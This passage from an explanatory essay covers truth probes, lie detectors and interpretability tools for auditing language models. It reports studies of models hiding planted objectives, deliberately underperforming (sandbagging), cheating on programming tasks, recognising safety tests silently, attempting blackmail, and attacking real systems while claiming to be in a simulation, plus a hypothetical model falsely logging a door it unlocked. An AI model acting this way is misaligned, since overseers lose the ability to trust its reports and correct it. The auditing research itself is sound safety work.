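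More recent work shows that the effect of negation depends on which layer of the model is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements at each layer. The probes from layers 4 to 10 separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly but got negated ones almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers worked on both.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before fine-tuning, probes trained on simple statements about cities classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. After fine-tuning, they classified them correctly. The direction found before fine-tuning probably recorded whether a city and a country belong together, so "Lyon is not in France" would score as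 highly as "Lyon is in France". A developer who trained the same probe on both versions of a model could therefore find a supposed "truth direction" in each, even though only the one in the fine-tuned version would respond to truth.

### Adding more laws of logic

CCS uses only the relation between a statement and its negation, so adding other logical laws might single out truth. Conjunctions can separate the truth from its exact reverse, as Burns and colleagues suggested. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to remove CCS's remaining need for labels.

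The sentence "Lyon is in France and Leeds is in Spain" is false, so reversing all the correct labels marks it true. But the reversal also marks "Lyon is in France" false, and a conjunction with a false part can't be true. Under the reversed labels, "and" behaves like "or", just as Sprevak's gate changes from AND to OR when we swap the labels on its voltages. The researcher can reject the reversed labels only because she knows what "and" means.

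The other patterns are harder to exclude. None of the four answers follows from the rest, so each of the sixteen patterns describes a way the world could have been. We can work out every negation and conjunction from any pattern without contradiction. This includes the pattern with all four answers wrong, as long as we work out the conjunctions from those answers instead of reversing the conjunctions too.

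Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even the full laws of probability would not come close to isolating truth. In the later *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give the example of being true at some other possible world, which is as coherent as being true at this one.

Burns suggested that a model might have so few truth-like features that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Real people's opinions are seldom fully consistent, so a strict consistency test might exclude some of them, but it might also exclude the model's own beliefs.

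### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, and hold that a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Some are formal and others depend on meaning or truth:

| Standard | What it requires | Formal or semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs we read off are mostly true, on subjects the model should know about | Semantic |
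| Coherence | They roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rephrasing | Formal, except for deciding which sentences mean the same |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | Formal |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Partly formal |

Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds. But researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online.

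Uniformity is meant to let a probe tested on settled questions work on unsettled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein regard it as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then we would have no single state to call its belief.

Use matters because a probe can extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses differently or not at all. Similarly, an investor whose uncle always wrongly predicts which shares will rise can do well by reversing the predictions, but the uncle still believes his original predictions and buys shares according to them.

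Researchers can test whether a model uses a belief-like state by changing that state and observing the model's output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, but recommends a newspaper after researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. We can describe the intervention and the change in output formally, but we have to interpret both to see the new advice as worse, and as what someone with a false belief about umbrellas would give. The test is also harder than it sounds, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, and the two will say different things.

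"Banana" and Alice's random opinions both fail on accuracy, but a state that represented what most people believe could do well on all four standards. It would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent and available for every subject, and a model that predicts human text would use it. Researchers could distinguish it from a representation of truth by testing the model on popular misconceptions, but they would have to know which beliefs were mistaken.

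### Newer searches and lie detectors

Researchers have continued to develop CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts it as an eigenvalue problem, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of how robust the results are. The argument about the sixteen patterns applies to any method whose objective depends only on how the scores for statements and their negations relate, however efficient the method is.

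*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels instead of a direction. The labels must be logically consistent, with the further condition that the model must be able to predict each one from the others. This condition excludes most arbitrary patterns, because a model can't predict labels that follow no rule it can recognize. The researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and report that it performed about as well as one trained with human supervision.

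That is a much more impressive practical result than the 71.2 per cent of 2022. But if Alice's views were systematic, labels that followed her opinions would also be predictable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still lists prominent features other than truth as a challenge for such methods.

The difference between truth and a coherent set of opinions matters in practice for lie detection. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the task was to separate correct from incorrect answers by the same character. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be coherent and can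 guide everything the model writes in that role, so neither a state's coherence nor its influence on the model's answers shows that it represents what the model itself takes to be true. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth does not coincide with other concepts, which people can build only if they know what is true.

It is still hard to find a method that works better than asking the model. In a 2025 post, Anthropic reported that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not ranked a true statement above a lie about 82 per cent of the time, even though some had been trained to tell those lies. Further honesty training raised this to 88 per cent.

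Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. On the instructed models, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the trained models, the two probes and a detector based on the model's output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the model's written reasoning still performed well, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent across lies and honest answers. Cooney attributes part of this success to how the trained models were chosen, because the evidence that they held the hidden beliefs also came from reading what they wrote.

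## Auditing states that nobody can name, 2024–2026

The lie detector that worked best in Cooney's tests used what a model wrote, but a model's written reasoning can mislead. In 2026 Anthropic investigated several security tests in which a faulty set-up had let its Claude models reach and attack real computer systems. Pierucci and colleagues recount that one model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer to the model that it was on the real internet did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its writing alone.

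Auditors examine a model's internal states to find out what causes its behaviour, so that a developer can decide whether to release, restrict or retrain it. They can start from content, by choosing a concept such as lying and looking for a state that matches it, or from form, by looking for a state that affects behaviour before asking what it means.

### Probes for something already named

The simplest content-based method is a probe trained on labelled examples. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models' answers to these prompts were a poor guide to the truth, but the best kind of probe, applied to the models' activations, recovered 89 per cent of the lost ability to separate true statements from false ones.

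An auditor can't use a labelled probe to find a state they have no concept of. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it can pick out any property with the right logical pattern. Sparse autoencoders also need no labels, but two training runs can produce different dictionaries, and someone still has to interpret the latents.

### Turning activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for describing activations in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original vector.

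```
h  = an activation vector of the model under study
z  = the verbalizer's description of h
h′ = the vector that the reconstructor produces from z

loss = ‖h − h′‖², averaged over many activation vectors

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / V
V = the vectors' average squared distance from their mean
```

The fraction is 1 for perfect reconstructions and 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average vector.

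The loss depends only on vectors, so the descriptions don't have to be true or even readable. The verbalizer could produce a code that only the reconstructor can decode, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text behind each vector, which gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relied on their ordinary meaning.

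Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions to vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random vector. This is good evidence that the state was related to reward.

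But the descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA's description included a source that did not appear in it. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more likely to be true. An auditor can check such claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model is thinking.

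More training does not necessarily solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but included more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that scores on all its tests improved early in training, but that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

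A description that lets the reconstructor recover a vector identifies the state but may not explain it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

### Detecting that a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes a safety test, so developers want to know whether it has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognized a test without saying so. They took 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if the NLA's description of any position referred to a test.

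They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests, and treated this 4 per cent as an approximate false-alarm rate. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a figure of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

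The method can also miss cases. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the researchers found by reading the model's output. They think this was because 50 positions covered too little of a very long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't show how strongly the model suspected a test.

### The J-space

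*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to look for states that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation vector would affect the model's final layer, at the current position in the text and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to detect a general readiness to produce a word rather than just its use in one context.

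```
h = an activation vector at one layer
J = the average effect on the final layer of small changes in h
U = the weights that turn the final layer into scores for words

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

norm rescales the vector.
softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
```

The lens gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary its own direction in activation space. The J-space consists of the vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

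When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model named one. They replaced the part of the activation along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger experiment, they split concept vectors into two parts, one inside the J-space, which typically had only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and one outside it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the other parts.

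The J-space can also affect decisions. In their version of the blackmail test, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

An auditor can't clear a model just because the lens shows nothing suspicious. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activations, and the basic lens has no directions for concepts that take several words to express. Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked its J-space, though it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve the J-space at all.

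### Finding a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the networks that score an assistant's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

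Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Their successful methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the audit with AI agents as the auditors. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models, not just list the habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts and agents without one in less than 3 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLAs helped agents find the common cause of the habits, but did not significantly increase the number of habits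 they found.

These results depend partly on how the researchers made the NLA. They did not train it on the invented documents, but it began as a copy of the model that had been trained on them, so its weights may have carried some of that information. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training a deliberately underperforming model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so using it to detect deliberate underperformance led to false alarms.

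### Designating a state without interpreting it

An NLA or a Jacobian lens can only describe a state in words that people already have. Pierucci and colleagues argue that models' internal states may therefore seem familiar because of how researchers look for them. They propose looking for xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for.

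To designate a state, a researcher only has to specify which one she is studying, for example by giving its coordinates or the procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means saying what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers begin with designation and then run four kinds of test:

- They should check that the same procedure finds the state across different prompts and datasets.
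- They should change the state and measure the effect, then compare this with the effect of equally large changes in random directions. The comparison should also rule out the possibility that the change has simply made the model's text less fluent.
- They should describe the state's geometry, such as how many dimensions it has, which other states are near it, and which transformations leave it unchanged.
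- They should settle the procedure and the outcome to be measured, then repeat the test on fresh data.

The outcome does not have to make sense to people. One of their hypothetical examples is a state that makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

A state that passes these tests is a candidate only if attempts to interpret it give weak or inconsistent results. This condition is hard to assess because descriptions of a state can disagree when people lack the right concept, but also when the descriptions are poor or the state combines several familiar features. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a state with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

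Their paper is a proposed research programme. It has not identified any representation beyond human concepts, and its examples of such representations are hypothetical.

### What Cantor's theorem shows

Pierucci and colleagues also use a theorem of Georg Cantor to argue that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. They define a property as any set of internal states. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all possible descriptions in a numbered list. If a model had infinitely many states, some properties would have no description.

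We can see why by numbering some of the states too and building a new set. The new set includes state 1 if description 1 doesn't apply to it, and excludes it otherwise. The same rule applies to state 2 and description 2, and so on. The new set therefore differs by at least one state from the set each description picks out, so no description on the list picks out the new set.

This argument applies to arbitrary sets of states, most of which have no significance for the model, as Pierucci and colleagues say. But an auditor who finds a direction and a threshold can write both down as a finite list of numbers that describes the property exactly. Any property she can detect with a written procedure also has a finite description. Cantor's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect her to discover a distinction beyond human concepts. She may not understand what her list of numbers represents, but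 the theorem is only about whether a description exists.

Real networks also have finitely many states, because computers store activations with limited precision. Two units with four possible values each have 16 states and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, properties, each of which we could describe by listing the states it includes. A layer of 4,096 units with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, so nobody could write out an arbitrary set of them. But a direction in that layer can be written as 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes.

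Pierucci and colleagues accept that, for finite networks, the only gap is between short descriptions and impossibly long ones. They say that only experiments can show whether trained models use distinctions beyond human concepts.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can run both versions on the same texts and subtract one set of activation vectors from the other. This makes more sense than it would for the separately trained networks in Leeds and Lyon, because the fine-tuned version starts with the original's weights and its units usually still correspond to the original's.

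Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They averaged the differences over the first few positions of unrelated texts. When they added this average to a model's activations, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. The trace largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into that data, so the method may be less effective on models with more varied training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines such comparisons with NLAs.

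Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare versions of a model. Their main example was a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They compared a normal model with three versions of this one, taken after training on documents about cheating, after training on programming tasks on which it learned to cheat, and after safety training.

The researchers gave each version of the model 40 ordinary programming requests and made it begin its answer with "I". They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the lens's ten highest-scoring words. These words appeared there often in all three versions that had read the documents, and almost never in the normal model. The signal was already substantial before the model practised cheating. It grew stronger with practice, then weakened after safety training but did not disappear. On requests that did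 not involve programming, the lens showed no signal in any version.

The researchers also tested the model with the planted objective from the 2025 audit. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its 25 highest-scoring words on all three kinds of prompt, including questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a model without the objective.

The differences are striking, but the researchers chose which words to count already knowing what each model had learned. They also compared each planted behaviour with only one normal model. The results therefore don't give a detection or false-alarm rate for models with unknown objectives.

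Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce new internal states. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a message from someone who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer felt pain. While the model was still processing the message, "unsafe" and "dangerous" were among the lens's highest-scoring words. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the corresponding words were "pain", "now" and "feels". The new state was a useful safety judgment, so an auditor who treated every new state as a warning sign would raise a false alarm.

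### Outputs produced by an unusual route

An auditor may have only one version of a model but many outputs that she trusts. She can record the activation vectors behind those outputs and calculate their average and usual variation. She then flags any new output whose activations fall far outside this range. For example, if the trusted activations along one direction average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 9 is four standard deviations from the average. This method, called mechanistic anomaly detection, does not require anyone to interpret the activations.

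Mallen and colleagues tried it on the models that gave wrong answers when "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their detector achieved an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it would give a randomly chosen untruthful output a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one 95 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The rate of false alarms depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. Suppose one output in a thousand is untruthful, and she chooses a threshold that flags 75 per cent of untruthful outputs and 5 per cent of normal ones. Among 100,000 outputs, she will correctly flag 75 of the 100 untruthful ones and wrongly flag 4,995 normal ones, so only about 1.5 per cent of her flags will be correct.

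Unusual activations may come from an unfamiliar language or a rare subject rather than from anything harmful. The detector can also miss harmful outputs that the model produces in its usual way, especially if the auditor has included similar outputs among her trusted examples.

### An unnamed direction that changes tool use

Suppose the company with the delivery robots also uses a language model to plan their routes. The model can consult a map, read door sensors, or use an override that unlocks doors remotely. The company fine-tunes it on a year of delivery records, and an auditor compares the old and new versions on 2,000 planning tasks. She finds the largest change along a direction she calls D17. The new model often has high values along D17, while the old one almost never does.

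She finalises her procedure, tests it on 1,000 fresh tasks and finds the same difference. The new model normally uses the override on 12 per cent of these tasks. When she increases its activations along D17, staying within the range that ordinary tasks produce, the figure rises to 30 per cent. Increasing them by the same amount along each of 99 random directions gives figures between 10 and 15 per cent. If D17 were no different from a random direction, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect. The fresh tasks matter because if she had tried 500 directions on the original tasks, about five would have passed this test by chance.

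Amplifying D17 shows what effects the state can have, but not whether it contributes to the model's usual behaviour. For each task, she therefore sets D17 to the value it had in the old model. Use of the override falls from 12 to 7 per cent, so D17 does contribute.

She also checks whether the old model already carried the information along another direction, by trying to predict the new model's D17 values from weighted sums of the old model's activations. If the predictions are accurate on fresh tasks, fine-tuning may only have made the information more prominent or given it a new use.

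The methods that produce words don't settle what D17 represents. The Jacobian lens gives different words at different layers, and an NLA's descriptions mention urgency on some tasks and permission on others. The auditor can still report several findings:

| Claim | Does it require an interpretation of D17? | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| D17 is often high in the new model and rarely in the old one | No | Look for D17 in later versions |
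| Amplifying D17 increases use of the override much more than random changes do | No | Require a person to approve overrides |
| Restoring the old values reduces use of the override | No | Try retraining the model or suppressing D17, and check for side effects |
| D17 is unusually high on a particular task | No | Have someone review that task |
| D17 represents urgency | Yes | Correct how the model judges urgency |
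| D17 makes the model deceive the company | Yes | Stop relying on the model's reports until someone has checked them |

A correlation is not enough to show that D17 represents urgency. Suppose D17 is high on most urgent deliveries and also on some routine ones that mention the word "today". It might represent urgency and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent something broader. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren illustrate it with a state that usually responds to dogs but also to a horse in poor light. They suggest looking at how later parts of the system use the state. If D17 also makes the model choose faster routes and postpone other deliveries, that would be evidence that it represents urgency.

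Calling D17 deceptive requires still more evidence, because using the override doesn't in itself mislead anyone. Suppose the model unlocks a door and then writes in the delivery log that it found the door open. The auditor can show the entry is false by checking the door's records. To show that the model was deceptive, she would also need evidence that it represented the door as having been locked and that it wrote the entry to mislead whoever read the log.

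The explanation may be innocent. Warehouse staff may have often unlocked doors remotely and recorded them as open, and the model may have learned to copy both habits. In that case, the company should correct the delivery records and retrain the model. If the model was deceiving the company, retraining it on better records might not be enough, and the company would have reason to doubt the model's other reports. Even before it knows which explanation is right, the company can require a person to approve every override.
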